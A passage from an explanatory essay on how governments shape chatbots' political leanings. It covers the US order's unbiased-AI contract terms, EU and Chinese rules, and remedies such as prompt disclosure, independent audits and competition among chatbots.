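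The order is also less neutral than its wording suggests. Brookings objects that the order defines ideological bias broadly enough to cover "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". These ideas are associated with the American left, and Brookings quotes no conservative equivalents from the order.

Officials have since turned it into contract terms. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires agencies to put both principles into every new contract for a language model. Government Executive (2025) reports that agencies also had to review existing contracts and update their policies by 11 March 2026. In May the Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff.

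The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard clause for AI contracts. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, and its two "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed parts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency made some of the changes that industry groups had requested and set 19 October as the starting date (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). On 23 October, Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, described a memo instructing the military's buyers on the same principles.

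There is little evidence so far that the order has changed what the public reads. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025 and found that Grok was the only mainstream one that had moved noticeably to the right. The contract terms did not exist yet, so the test can't measure their effect. A company could also sell the government a separate version and leave its public chatbot unchanged. But large customers have influence without passing any law about speech, as early American parties knew when they gave printing contracts to friendly newspapers.

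The European Union relies more on disclosure and risk assessment. Its AI Act of 2024 has no general requirement of political neutrality, but it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and public debate. The European Media Freedom Act requires news outlets to disclose who owns them, information that almost every answer in NewsGuard's audit left out.

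China's 2023 AI rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. The rules also require developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex and age, which shows that a government can oppose stereotypes in AI systems while making political slant compulsory.

### Remedies and who would define neutrality

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Companies could publish their system prompts with a dated record of every change, and chatbots could name the owner of each news site they cite. Saying that a Republican-aligned group runs a site is a statement of fact, unlike a reliability score, and doesn't require anyone to define neutrality. Hall also wants companies to document when a model stays neutral, when it asserts facts and how it handles uncertainty. But disclosure has limits. Scarso and colleagues caught Grok changing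 after xAI had promised to publish its prompts, and publishing a prompt doesn't reveal a slant that came from training.

Outside audits can find that kind of slant. Brookings proposes a shared standard that independent evaluators could apply to every model, so the public doesn't have to rely on tests the developers designed. A single standard would make results easier to compare, but companies would train their models to pass it, and its choice of topics would become the official definition of balance. Hall warns against leaving that choice to an "expert-driven monoculture" and would have auditors check whether companies are open about their methods, not which answers they reach. Several auditors with different politics and sources of income would be safer than one. Each would need access to the products people use, with their hidden instructions and memory, and an archive of answers to compare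 over time.

Brookings also suggests recruiting raters with a wider range of political views. That may make little difference if the lean is already in the base model or in the rules the raters follow.

Competition helped to loosen the parties' hold on American newspapers. Users can likewise choose among chatbots with different politics, but someone who picks a chatbot for its owner's politics may not get them. Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question in the Brookings test, but its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions when Brookings repeated them. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets but still came out on the left in both quizzes. Brookings fears that more partisan chatbots would divide the public further, though in the study by Stray and colleagues most people liked balanced answers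 nearly as much as answers from their own side.

Competition also adds little variety if most developers train on the same web text, because a new company's model will have much the same slant as the others. Training models on different text would help more than having different owners. Open-weight models let outsiders make changes that the original company would not.

The riskiest remedy is to let a government define neutrality and punish companies whose models don't meet the definition. The American order shows how quickly such a definition can incorporate one side's ideas, and a later president could replace the order's list with another. A law that required companies to record their instructions, name the owners of their sources and admit outside auditors would give officials far less room to favor one side, because none of those duties depends on which answer is right. Officials would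 still have to choose the auditors, however, and a government could use that choice to influence chatbots' politics.
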